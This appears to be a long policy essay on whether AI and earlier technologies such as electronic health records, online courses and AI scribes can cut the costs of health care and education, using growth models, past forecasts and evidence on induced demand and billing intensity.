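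HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) distinguishes efficiencies from savings. An efficiency means spending less for the same output or getting more output for the same money. A saving is any other cut in planned spending, such as cancelling a project. The health department reported £6.4 billion of efficiencies and £4.0 billion of savings. Across government, technology and digital transformation appears to account for only £366 million of the efficiencies, or 4 per cent. Departments supplied these figures without independent audit, but the figures are net of the costs of making the changes.

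Budgets can also improve for reasons that have little to do with productivity, and an analyst might wrongly credit the improvement to better technology. The health department needed a top-up of only £0.4 billion in 2025–26, after £15.8 billion the year before. Harvey-Rich and Warner (2026), in *Is the era of annual NHS top-ups over?*, found that productivity had grown at a very similar rate in both years. The larger differences were a more generous initial budget and slower growth in staffing and hospital activity. The number of clinical support staff fell by 2 per cent. An NHS leaders' organisation said that staying within budget had meant cutting services and staffing in some areas, according to Healthcare Management's *Slower recruitment and hospital activity growth help slash NHS top-up*.

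### Why one gain is not enough

In the example, the service would have to cut its cost by about 1.5 per cent every year to hold relative unit cost steady. Because staff account for 70 per cent of cost, it would need to remove 2.1 per cent of the remaining staff hours per patient each year and cut the wage bill by the full value of those hours. Hours per patient would fall by about a fifth after ten years and by nearly half after thirty. A single tool for writing notes could provide the first few years of these savings, but the service would then have to find other tasks to automate.

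Repeated gains get harder because of what *Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (Baumol, Blackman and Wolff, 1985) called asymptotic stagnancy. Some activities combine, in fairly fixed proportions, a part whose productivity grows fast and a part whose productivity hardly grows. Computing, for example, needed both hardware, which was getting cheaper very quickly, and programmers. At first, the total cost of such an activity falls. But as the fast-improving part gets cheaper, it makes up less of the total, which starts to behave like the cost of the human part.

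The table applies this to a service that initially spends half its money on automated work and half on people. The automated part gets 10 per cent cheaper each year relative to other goods, while the human part gets 1.5 per cent more expensive.

| Year | Automated part | Human part | Total cost | Human share | Change over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | −4% |
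| 10 | 17 | 58 | 75 | 77% | −1.2% |
| 20 | 6 | 67 | 73 | 92% | +0.5% |
| 30 | 2 | 78 | 80 | 97% | +1.2% |
| 40 | 1 | 91 | 91 | 99% | +1.4% |

The service gets cheaper for about 16 years, long enough that technology might seem to have cured the cost disease, but then its cost starts to rise. By year 40 it is rising almost as fast as the cost of the human part alone, although the machines are still improving at the same rate. After about 46 years the service costs as much as it did at the start, which is still half what it would cost by then without any automated part.

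The service can escape this pattern only if machines keep taking over parts of the human work. Aghion, Jones and Jones modeled this process across the economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They started from an older model in which automating more tasks raises both the economy's growth rate and the share of income that goes to owners of machines. In the twentieth century, automation continued but both figures stayed fairly steady, so they assumed that tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Machines take over more tasks every year, but those tasks get cheaper, so people still earn a large share of income from the rest, even when automation is nearly complete.

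### Weak links

Weak links are tasks that every unit of output needs and that limit the total however cheap the other tasks become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculated how much an economy would gain if machines could do some of its tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of total cost spent on the automated tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is one half, the exponent is one and the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Half of all paid work is worth a third of the economy, so if machines took it over, output would rise by 50 per cent. With σ at 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti think more realistic, that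 gain would be a little under 20 per cent.

A hospital can do better than the formula suggests, because the staff who used to do the automated task can leave the payroll or do other work. If that task made up a share *s* of total cost and each patient still needs a fixed amount of everything else, care per pound rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), even when tasks cannot replace each other at all. In the example, record-keeping takes 25 per cent of staff hours, or 17.5 per cent of total cost, so free software that did it perfectly would allow about 21 per cent more care for the same money.

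The limit on how much more of a service a budget can buy rises steeply when little human work is left. Automating half the cost of a service at most doubles what a given budget can buy. Automating 90 per cent multiplies it by at most ten, and automating 95 per cent by at most twenty. Forecasts of AI's effects therefore depend heavily on the last few tasks, which are the hardest to predict.

Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence supports the idea that gains must keep spreading to new tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, total factor productivity would have grown 87 per cent less by 2023. Businesses automated about 1.7 per cent of their remaining human tasks each year. That is a little less than the 2.1 per cent of hours that the service in the example would have to save each year, though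 tasks and hours are different measures.

These estimates are rough. Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. If automation was really half as fast as they measured, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. But other evidence supports the case for weak links. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s to 3 per cent. We would expect this if cheap computing cannot easily replace other inputs.

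Jones and Tonetti also ran two simulations of the future. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than on its previous trend. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides for a talk in May 2026, raises this to 15 per cent. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped describing a real economy, but it shows how much the outcome depends on whether any human tasks remain.

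If some tasks still need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year. They write that the economy then "ultimately succumbs to the Baumol cost disease". They expect that people will probably still do some tasks for several more decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten class.

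### If robots take over the remaining tasks

The opposing case is that AI and robots will soon do those tasks too, so a shortage of human labour will no longer limit growth. The blog Bayesian Investor argued in July 2026 that robots would be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and predicted economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from a century in which each machine did one kind of job, and their data end between 2017 and 2023. Newer AI systems can transfer what they learn from one task to another. If robots can do the same, the many tasks that have been slow to automate could be automated within a few years, though energy and materials might still limit growth.

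Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that Jones and Tonetti treat new ideas as improving all tasks alike, whereas in practice companies aim their research at whatever is scarce and expensive. If labour made up 92 per cent of the cost of a service, as in year 20 of the table, an inventor who could replace or speed up that work would have a huge market. Coey also points out that in the model either a person or a machine does each task, but a nurse working with a good robot might get steadily faster at a task that neither could do alone.

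The argument about general-purpose AI is strongest for work with text and images, where one model can already do many different jobs. It is weaker for personal care. Bayesian Investor forecasts the automation of tasks "needed for economic growth", but concedes that something may prevent the automation of dementia care. That exception matters greatly for the cost disease. If productivity elsewhere grew by 30 per cent a year, wages kept pace and dementia care did not improve, an hour of that care would cost nearly 14 times as much relative to goods after ten years. Under the fastest growth forecasts, the cost disease in care would therefore either end or become worse than ever, depending on whether robots can provide the care and whether people will accept it from them.

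A ministry can largely ignore this disagreement when it sets next year's hospital budget, because even the optimists do not expect capable robots by then. The disagreement matters much more when the ministry decides how many nurses to train, since a nurse who qualifies in 2030 may work until the 2070s. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the paths with and without full automation look the same for 75 years, so the ministry could not tell from early economic growth figures which path the country was on. A better early sign would be a steady fall in the staff hours that care homes and hospitals need for each person, without a loss of quality.

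## Comparing the estimate with earlier technologies

An estimate built up from tasks and minutes can look precise and still be far too high, because it omits anything the estimator overlooked. One check is to look at how forecasts for earlier technologies turned out. In 2005, researchers predicted large savings from electronic health records, and in 2012 the founders of online course companies promised even more. Enough time has passed to compare those forecasts with the actual savings.

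### Electronic health records

In 2005 most American doctors still kept their notes on paper. In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, estimated that electronic records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. In *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, Hillestad (2008) told the Senate that the efficiency savings came to about 4 per cent of health spending. Three-quarters of these savings would come from hospitals, through shorter stays, better scheduling, fewer duplicate tests and less administrative work for nurses. Buying and installing the systems would cost about $120 billion over 15 years.

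A 4 per cent saving would have offset less than three years of the cost disease in the two-sector example, so the forecast was modest compared with today's claims about AI.

RAND also assumed that 90 per cent of hospitals and doctors would adopt the records, that the systems could exchange information, and that hospitals and clinics would reorganise their work around them. In its 2005 paper, it described the figures as "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen" (quoted in Kellermann and Jones, 2013). According to Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005), a doctor writing in the same journal issue as RAND's paper thought there were too many unknowns to estimate net savings accurately, though he expected the benefits to exceed the costs.

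The most useful critique came from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws for Congress. Hagen and Richmond (2008), in *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology*, found several reasons why the figure was too high:

- RAND used only studies that had found benefits. It put the other results down to poor or unfinished implementation.
- It assumed that shorter hospital stays would cut costs in proportion. But if a hospital does the same tests in fewer days, much of the cost just moves to earlier in the stay.
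- About half of doctors worked in small practices, where the person who fetched the paper charts also booked appointments and sent out bills. Less filing did not let the practice cut a job.
- Insurers often paid doctors for each visit and test, so a doctor who avoided a duplicate test could lose income.

RAND also compared its projection with a world in which health IT adoption stayed at its 2004 level. The Congressional Budget Office's *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) explained that adoption was already growing, so a new law could produce only part of the saving. Health technology companies had paid for RAND's study, but the budget office said its objections concerned the analysis and how people had used it in the policy debate.

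Congress went ahead in 2009 with subsidies for electronic health records. By December 2016 the government had paid hospitals and doctors $23.8 billion through Medicare, the insurance programme for older Americans, according to CMS (2016), the agency that runs it. Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, had paid out another $9.3 billion by February 2015 (CMS, 2015). The total was at least $33 billion, on top of what hospitals spent themselves. The subsidies worked in one respect, which was getting hospitals to adopt the records. Fewer than one in ten hospitals had even a basic electronic record in 2008, and more than eight in ten had one by 2015.

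The savings RAND had forecast did not follow. RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013) concluded that the systems were neither connected to each other nor easy to use, and that many providers had not changed how they worked. RAND also noted that annual health spending had grown by $800 billion since its forecast. That increase is weak evidence that the savings failed to appear, because spending could have grown almost as much with the full $81 billion saving.

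Studies that compare hospitals are better evidence. The economist Leila Agha used Medicare data from 1998 to 2005 and found no cost savings even five years after hospitals adopted the technology. David Dranove and his colleagues studied thousands of hospitals between 1996 and 2009 and found that costs rose at first. After three years, costs fell at hospitals in places where IT skills were probably easier to find, such as cities. Elsewhere, costs were still higher after six years. Both studies mainly cover years before the subsidies, when systems were less advanced.

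Electronic records also moved work from cheaper staff to more expensive ones. A review led by Lise Poissant, published in the same year as RAND's forecast, found that nurses with bedside computers spent about a quarter less time on documentation, while doctors spent 17.5 per cent more. Some doctors who had dictated their notes to a typist now typed them themselves. In 2016 Christine Sinsky and her colleagues reported that the 57 American doctors they observed spent 49 per cent of their office day on electronic records and desk work, and 27 per cent with patients. Paper records took time too, so computers do not account for all of the 49 per cent, but these offices were far less efficient than RAND had imagined.

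Some organisations did better. Kaiser Permanente, which combines a health insurer with its own hospitals and doctors, used its records to replace some office visits with telephone calls and emails. Kaiser kept the saving when a patient didn't need to come in, whereas an independent doctor paid by the visit would have lost a fee. Hagen and Richmond also cite the American health service for veterans, which said that its system had lowered costs and improved care. Whether the same software saved money could therefore depend on who paid the bills.

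### Online courses

In 2012 Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford professor who had founded the online course company Udacity, predicted that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education, according to Past Speaks' *Fifty years from now, there will be only ten institutions* (2012). Free online courses from famous universities were attracting huge numbers of students, and teaching each additional student cost almost nothing.

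William Bowen, who had written *Performing Arts* with Baumol and later led Princeton University, asked that year whether this could cure the cost disease. He had been sceptical in 2000, when universities that taught online seemed to need more support staff and software without spending less on anything else. In *Costs and Productivity in Higher Education*, Bowen (2012) called himself a convert. He now thought online courses could teach well at lower cost, because internet access was wider and faster, storage was cheaper and attitudes were changing. His colleagues had run a trial at public universities in New York and Maryland, randomly assigning students to an ordinary statistics course or to one taught mainly by interactive software, with one class a week. The two groups did equally well in pass rates, exam questions and a national test. This was also true of students from poorer families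 and those with weaker grades.

Bowen's team then simulated the effect on staff costs. Spending on pay fell by 36 to 57 per cent for courses that a university would normally teach in several separate classes. Bowen described these figures as little more than rough guesses. They exclude the cost of developing the course, but also the savings on classrooms.

He was less confident that universities would keep the savings. He had helped create JSTOR, a digital library that saves academics a great deal of time, and knew of no university that had responded by asking them to teach more. He expected that, without firm leadership, universities would spend the gains from online teaching on improving what they already did. His answer to whether online teaching would fix the cost disease was "No, not by itself", though he thought it could help.

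#### What happened to completion and prices

Most people who registered for the free courses did not finish them. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019), in *The MOOC Pivot*, analysed 12.7 million registrations for courses from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. More than half of the people who registered never opened the course. Among those who did, 5 per cent completed it in 2013–14 and 3 per cent in 2017–18. Many were just browsing, but even among those who had said they intended to finish, 15 per cent did so in 2017–18. The rate was 46 per cent for people who had paid for a certificate.

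Researchers tested five ways to raise completion rates in massive open online courses (MOOCs), including asking students to plan their studies. They expected medium to large effects but found little lasting improvement among a quarter of a million students, according to the Harvard Gazette's *In intervention study, MOOCs don't make the grade* (2020). MOOC companies turned to selling online degrees with universities, at a half or a quarter of the usual price of online professional degrees in America. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente warned that the students who struggle most online need tutors and advisers, and that paying for this support could bring the cost back up to that of a campus degree.

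Deming, Goldin and colleagues (2015) found in *Can Online Learning Bend the Higher Education Cost Curve?* that the median price of a mainly online American college fell by 34 per cent between 2006 and 2013, after inflation. Private colleges that taught mainly in person cut their prices by about 8 per cent, while less selective public universities raised theirs by 9 per cent. But in 2006 the government lifted a rule that had kept mainly online colleges out of its student aid programme, so competition may explain part of the fall.

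Differences between campuses of the same public university are more informative. When the share of students studying entirely online was ten percentage points higher, the price was about 1.4 per cent lower. If that pattern held across the full range, a fully online campus would charge about 13 per cent less than one with no online students. In the two-sector example, that would offset about nine years of the cost disease. Deming and colleagues made the same comparison among private colleges and found no clear effect.

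The quality of online education may also have been lower. Deming and colleagues cite two studies in which economics students got worse grades after moving online. In their own experiment with fictitious job applications, employers were less likely to contact applicants with business degrees from online for-profit colleges than applicants with the same degree from less selective public colleges. If a cheaper degree is worth less, the cost of a given quality of education has fallen by less than the price of the degree.

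#### Georgia Tech's online degree

The best example of a lower price is at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which began to offer its highly ranked master's degree in computer science online in 2014. It had help from Udacity, the company whose founder had expected nearly all universities to disappear. The online degree cost about $7,000, less than a sixth of the in-person price, according to NBER's *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?*, a research summary. Students take courses modelled on those on campus, have to meet the same standards and get the same degree. More than 10,000 had graduated by the programme's tenth anniversary, according to Georgia Tech's *2024 OMSCS Annual Report*.

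Georgia Tech probably lowered its cost per student by a great deal. A low price can hide a subsidy, but a university would struggle to lose money on thousands of students for a decade. Education Next's *1,700 Students Begin a Computer-Science Master’s Degree Through Georgia Tech’s Online Program* reported that the university could admit 61 per cent of online applicants, compared with 13 per cent for the campus version.

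The programme did not reduce total spending on education. Goodman, Melkers and Pallais (2016), in the working paper behind the NBER summary, found that it mainly served people in mid-career who would not otherwise have taken such a degree. They expected the programme to raise the number of Americans earning a master's in computer science each year by about 7 per cent. These students already had a first degree and a clear reason to finish, so schools might not get the same result.

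#### Television and computers in classrooms

Schools have tried to teach with machines for longer. Mexico's Telesecundaria, which began in 1968, broadcast lessons to rural secondary schools where each class had one teacher instead of several subject specialists. The economist Laia Navarro-Sola found that it kept pupils in education longer and raised their later earnings. It shows that technology can stand in for scarce teachers, though Mexico used it mainly to open schools in places that had none. Computers in ordinary classrooms have a weaker record. In a large trial for the American education department, reported in 2007, pupils whose teachers used reading and maths software scored no higher than other pupils.

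### Technologies that did replace people's time

Medicine has several strong examples of technology reducing the work required, although electronic records in health care and free online courses in education do not seem to have done so.

In the early 1950s, people with tuberculosis often spent months in a sanatorium, where nurses looked after them day and night. Later that decade, researchers in Madras, India, randomly assigned 193 patients to a year of drug treatment either in a sanatorium or at home. Those at home did nearly as well, despite poor food and crowded housing. As drugs spread, sanatoriums in rich countries closed or found other uses. Polio vaccines removed the need for treatment by preventing the disease. Paralytic polio cases in the United States fell from more than 21,000 in 1952 to 61 in 1965, so hospitals no longer needed wards full of patients in iron lungs.

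Day surgery removed the need for overnight nursing after some operations. Patients once stayed in hospital for days after cataract surgery, and now nearly all go home within hours. The operation still needs a surgeon and theatre staff. Smaller incisions and better anaesthetics made early discharge possible, and payment rules encouraged it. In 1983 Medicare began to pay American hospitals a fixed price per admission, so they kept the saving when a patient left early.

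Technology has partly relieved the cost disease even for string quartets. Four musicians still need 45 minutes to play a Schubert quartet, but millions of people can listen to the recording. Recorded sound also replaced live musicians in American cinemas, where about 20,000 who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs within a few years of the switch to soundtracks in the late 1920s. Whether technology cured the cost disease in music depends on whether the service is defined as hearing music or attending a live performance.

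These technologies removed a whole stage of the work, including parts that no machine could do. In the 1950s, no machine could wash a tuberculosis patient, but a drug made most of the nursing unnecessary. Electronic records, in contrast, changed only one task in a visit. AI might therefore reduce the need for care staff more by helping scientists find a drug that delays dementia than by writing care workers' notes. The effect of such a drug is much harder to include in a budget, and people who avoid one illness may live to need care for another.

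Fewer hospital patients can also mean that the cost of care has moved elsewhere. American state mental hospitals had about 559,000 patients in 1955 and fewer than 100,000 by the mid-1990s. New drugs helped many patients to live independently, but others ended up in nursing homes, in prison or in the care of their families. A hospital's accounts would show a saving in every case.

### What is different about AI

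Two of RAND's explanations for the missing savings may apply less to AI. Electronic records were hard to use because staff had to turn what they saw and heard into typed notes, codes and ticked boxes. AI can work from ordinary speech and writing, as AI scribes do, and may also be able to read a letter or a record from another hospital whose system uses a different format. Some of the time saved will be time that electronic records added through extra typing, but saving it is still a gain compared with today.

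AI also fills a gap in the online courses of 2012, because an AI tutor can often explain to a student where her own proof went wrong, which a recorded lecture could not do. However, an AI tutor still can't make an unmotivated student start studying.

Payment rules and staffing norms do not change with the software. If an insurer pays for each visit, a clinic that uses AI to avoid visits loses money, just as it would have in 2005. People also expect more as more becomes possible. Bowen described universities that used any spare money for smaller classes and more contact with teachers, because that was how they competed. If a school adopts AI tutors, parents may soon regard them as normal and still want small classes.

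Optimists can reply that the earlier savings were only delayed. Bowen recalled that factories first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with one big motor and keeping the old system of belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor and could rearrange the work. Dranove's city hospitals, whose costs fell only after three years, fit this account. So do American shops and banks, where computers raised productivity in the 1990s after years of disappointment. But most American hospitals have had electronic records for more than a decade, and the savings that RAND described have still not generally appeared. These delays are a good reason to doubt that AI will produce savings within five years, but they are weaker evidence that savings will come within 20.

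### Discounting a new forecast

Liu cites an estimate of a 5 to 10 per cent cut in American health spending within five years, whereas RAND expected a 4 per cent cut after as long as 15 years. AI would therefore have to produce savings roughly four to eight times as fast as RAND forecast, and that forecast proved far too optimistic. This is possible, since AI is a more capable technology, but anyone who makes the claim should explain why the savings would come so much faster.

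Comparing early figures with later ones also gives a rough discount:

| Technology | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic health records | 4% of health spending | No general saving found |
| Online teaching | 36–57% of a course's teaching pay, in a simulation | About 13% off the price of a fully online public campus |
| AI scribes | 69% less documentation time, in a simulation | 10% less in clinics |
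| Microsoft 365 Copilot in British government | 6% of the working day, as reported by staff | No evidence of higher productivity in one department |

The later figures range from zero to about a third of the early ones. An analyst whose forecast of a 7 per cent saving is based on simulations or staff surveys might therefore plan for between zero and 2.5 per cent. This rule of thumb comes from four cases, and the paired figures do not always measure the same thing. It should not apply to results from randomised trials in everyday practice, such as the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, because those results already reflect much of what goes wrong. Georgia Tech's degree shows that a service redesigned from the start can do better than this rule predicts.

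Before using any savings forecast, an analyst, manager or voter can ask:

- Is this what could happen or what the author expects to happen? If it depends on other changes, how likely is each of them?
- Did the author count the studies that found no saving?
- How much of the saving would happen anyway, without the new spending?
- Whose work shrinks and whose grows? An hour saved by a clerk does not pay for an hour lost by a doctor.
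- Does the technology remove a whole stage of the service, or only shorten one task?
- Who pays for it, and who keeps the saving?
- Were the people in the trial keener or better prepared than the patients, pupils or staff who will use it?
- Could the cost reappear in a care home, in another department's budget or in a family's unpaid work?
- Which figure, measured within two or three years, would show that the forecast was wrong?

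## Allowing for extra demand and higher billing

A service can become cheaper to produce and still take more of the budget, because total spending is the price per unit times the number of units. Suppose a health service provides 1,000 treatments a year at £100 each, and AI cuts the cost of each treatment by 10 per cent.

| Response of demand | Treatments | Cost of each | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
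| Before AI | 1,000 | £100 | £100,000 |
| No change | 1,000 | £90 | £90,000 |
| 3% more treatments | 1,030 | £90 | £92,700 |
| 15% more treatments | 1,150 | £90 | £103,500 |

If the cost of each treatment falls by 10 per cent, total spending falls by 10 per cent only if the number of treatments stays the same. If the number rises by about 11 per cent or more (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11), spending does not fall at all.

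Past behaviour suggests a response between those in the last two rows. With the elasticity of 0.67 that Bastani and colleagues use for European public services, a 10 per cent fall in relative cost raises use by about 7 per cent, so spending falls by 3 or 4 per cent. But that estimate covers only the response to cost. AI could also make care easier to get or find undiagnosed illnesses, and either would raise use even if unit cost stayed the same.

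The price insurers or governments pay may not fall along with the cost. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates health technology, cites an estimate that AI could save American health care $200 billion to $360 billion a year, but warns that hospitals may keep the gains without reducing their prices. If the provider in the example still charged £100 a treatment and treated 3 per cent more patients, insurers would pay 3 per cent more, even though each treatment cost less to provide.

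### Why people may use more care

Insurance or taxes cover most of the price of care, so a fall in its cost would not by itself bring many more patients to the doctor. Shorter waits are more likely to. The University of California, San Francisco, reports that its doctors saw 0.8 more patients a week, a rise of 2.8 per cent, after adopting AI scribes. Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* reports that a Florida hospital group had 6 per cent more appointments a day about a year after it introduced scribes, though other changes may have contributed. Extra appointments help people who would otherwise have waited or gone without, but they add to spending, as do the tests and drugs that follow.

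Earlier detection can either raise or lower spending. Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025), in *The Fiscal Frontier*, cite a simulation in which AI-assisted colonoscopies prevented about 7,200 cases of bowel cancer and saved $290 million a year. They also cite an estimate that over 30 years doctors diagnosed 1.3 million American women with breast cancers that would never have caused symptoms. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Treating those cancers costs money now, and whether it saves money later depends on how many of them would have become dangerous.

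New treatments found with AI's help could add more to spending than any of this. In the studies that Harris and colleagues cite, technological change accounts for an average of 35 per cent of the growth in health spending.

A cure that eventually pays for itself may still strain the budget for years. In *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office says it estimates the cost of such therapies by taking the government's share of the treatment cost, subtracting later savings from better health, and then allowing for the effect of longer lives on taxes and spending. Its standard estimates cover only ten years, so they can include the full price of a gene therapy but only part of the savings.

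### Longer lives and the federal budget

Longer lives are the most expensive of these effects in simulations by Harris and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They estimated how AI in medicine could change the US federal deficit by 2044 through spending on Medicare and on Social Security, the state pension. In their model, AI affects this spending by changing death rates, the amount of care each older person uses, and the price of that care. The table shows the four scenarios, with changes in use and price measured against the growth officials already expect.

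| Scenario | Yearly fall in death rates | Yearly growth in use of care | Yearly growth in price of care | Deficit in 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lives only | 2% | No change | No change | 0.9% of GDP larger |
| Modest improvement | 2% | 0.5 points slower | 0.5 points slower | 0.3% smaller |
| Major improvement, less care needed | 3% | 1 point slower | 1 point slower | 0.82% smaller |
| Major improvement, more people seek care | 3% | 1 point faster | 1 point slower | 1.63% larger |

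The best and worst outcomes are almost 2.5 per cent of GDP apart. Both are based on the same rate of medical improvement and the same slow growth in prices, and their assumptions differ only in how much care people use.

In the worst scenario, the extra use of care almost exactly cancels the slower growth in prices, so Medicare spends about as much per person as it would have without AI. The deficit grows because 82.4 million Americans are 65 or older in 2044, instead of 73.2 million, and the extra people need pensions as well as care. In the best scenario, there are just as many older people, but Medicare spends roughly 30 per cent less on each, which more than covers the cost of their longer lives.

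These figures illustrate what could happen and are not forecasts. Harris and colleagues chose the changes in use and price themselves, call them "highly speculative", and say that even their direction is unknown. The assumed falls in death rates are also steep compared with the official projection of 0.74 per cent a year. Japan's death rates fell by about 6 per cent a year between 1948 and 1958, but it was recovering from a war. The model leaves out Medicaid, which pays for much of America's nursing-home care, and any effect of AI on productivity in the wider economy. In a later Brookings paper that includes faster growth, the deficit falls from about 6 per cent of GDP to as little as 2 per cent, although side effects could cancel more than half of that gain (Fortune, 2026).

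In written answers after a hearing in January 2024, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) told Congress that there was not enough evidence to project AI's overall effect on federal health spending. CBO said AI might save money by preventing illness or unnecessary care, but might also raise costs by encouraging expensive new technologies or identifying more patients who could benefit from treatment. CBO's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* also describes the direction, size and timing of AI's effects on the federal budget as a whole as uncertain. A finance ministry that includes savings from medical AI in its plans should therefore also publish a scenario in which AI raises health spending.

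### Higher bills for the same care

In the United States, AI can also raise spending without changing the care patients receive. Doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, depending on how complex the decisions were or how long the visit took. Hospitals get more for an admission if the patient's record lists complications. A more detailed record can therefore justify a larger bill. Insurers call the average severity recorded on bills "coding intensity", and it has been rising for years.

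In the San Francisco study, doctors who adopted scribes billed 5.8 per cent more, measured in the units insurers use to set fees, or about $3,000 a year per doctor. They saw 2.8 per cent more patients, so about half of the increase came from billing more per visit. Insurers did not reject a larger share of their claims, which suggests the notes supported the bills. Jay Holmgren, who led the study, said it was still unclear whether the doctors were providing more services or just coding differently. The doctors volunteered to use the scribes, and all worked for one health system.

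Larger increases are harder to attribute to AI. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined bills from six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for existing ones. But scribes spread mainly towards the end of that period, the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, and there was no comparison group. In American doctors' offices generally, the share of existing patients' visits billed at level 4 also rose, from 38.5 per cent in 2018 to 45 per cent in 2023.

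#### The insurers' evidence

The most detailed evidence from insurers concerns hospital admissions. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent in the tenth of hospitals with the largest increases, and from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent in the rest. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 per cent between 2023 and 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that rise to coding that was not matched by more care.

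They then examined anaemia caused by blood loss in childbirth, a diagnosis that should be reflected in the treatment given. At hospitals where this diagnosis had become much more common, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 per cent of maternity admissions, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. Hospitals' defenders reply in an article from the hospital finance association HFMA that doctors often treat such anaemia with iron or simply monitor it, so the lack of a transfusion does not make the diagnosis wrong.

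Both sides may be partly right. The other hospitals recorded this anaemia in about 8 per cent of maternity admissions throughout, so the hospitals that started at 4 per cent had probably been missing real cases. But their rate rose to 12.3 per cent, more than catching up would explain. One insurer audited a hospital system where the rate had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent, and the insurer's obstetrician found that fewer than a fifth of the cases met the clinical criteria. That system was an extreme case, and the insurer had a financial interest in the result.

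The study shows only that coding intensity rose while hospitals were adopting AI, not that AI caused the increase, because it did not compare hospitals with and without the software. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* goes further, saying that AI coding tools "may be" behind $663 million of inpatient spending, with at least another $1.67 billion of outpatient spending linked to more aggressive coding. It also says that one hospital's recorded complexity rose by 6.7 per cent after the hospital announced its use of AI, compared with 0.9 per cent at others in the state. The association says that the anaemia diagnoses added $22 million to costs in one year, but the study gives that figure for the three-year period.

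Surveys of insurers are weaker evidence still. The consultancy PwC expects the medical costs of employers' health plans to rise by 9 per cent in 2027, and 70 per cent of insurers ranked providers' AI tools among the top three causes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Healthcare costs poised to jump 9% in 2027*. PwC consulted actuaries at 27 insurers (AJMC, 2026), who represent one side of a dispute over money. PwC had also revised its figure for 2026 up to 9 per cent, so it expects costs to grow no faster in 2027 than in 2026. In April 2026 Axios reported that good data were still lacking for 2025, when scribes came into wide use.

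#### The providers' reply

Doctors and hospitals say that their earlier notes left out work they had done. Bobby DuPre, who oversees clinical information systems at the hospital group FMOL Health, says that exhausted doctors often write only enough to justify a level 3 bill (summarised in Advisory Board, 2026). The scribe's fuller note may show that the visit qualified for level 4 or 5. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, agree that busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how difficult a decision was. If so, insurers were paying too little before, and the higher bills correct the mistake.

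Hospitals also say their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to an ageing population and to simpler cases moving out of hospitals. It cites a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are, which rose by about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024. But that measure depends on the diagnoses that hospitals record, so more intensive coding would raise it too. AI scribes now make it possible to compare a random sample of bills with recordings of the visits. If independent auditors did this, the results would be far better evidence than either side has produced.

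#### AI on both sides of the bill

Insurers have responded with their own automation. According to Dai and colleagues, Cigna began in October 2025 to automatically lower many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the notes clearly supported the higher level. The AHA complains that some insurers do this without reading the notes, and that hospitals then have to appeal to get paid. It adds that insurers have themselves exaggerated how ill their members are, since Medicare pays private plans more for members with more diagnoses.

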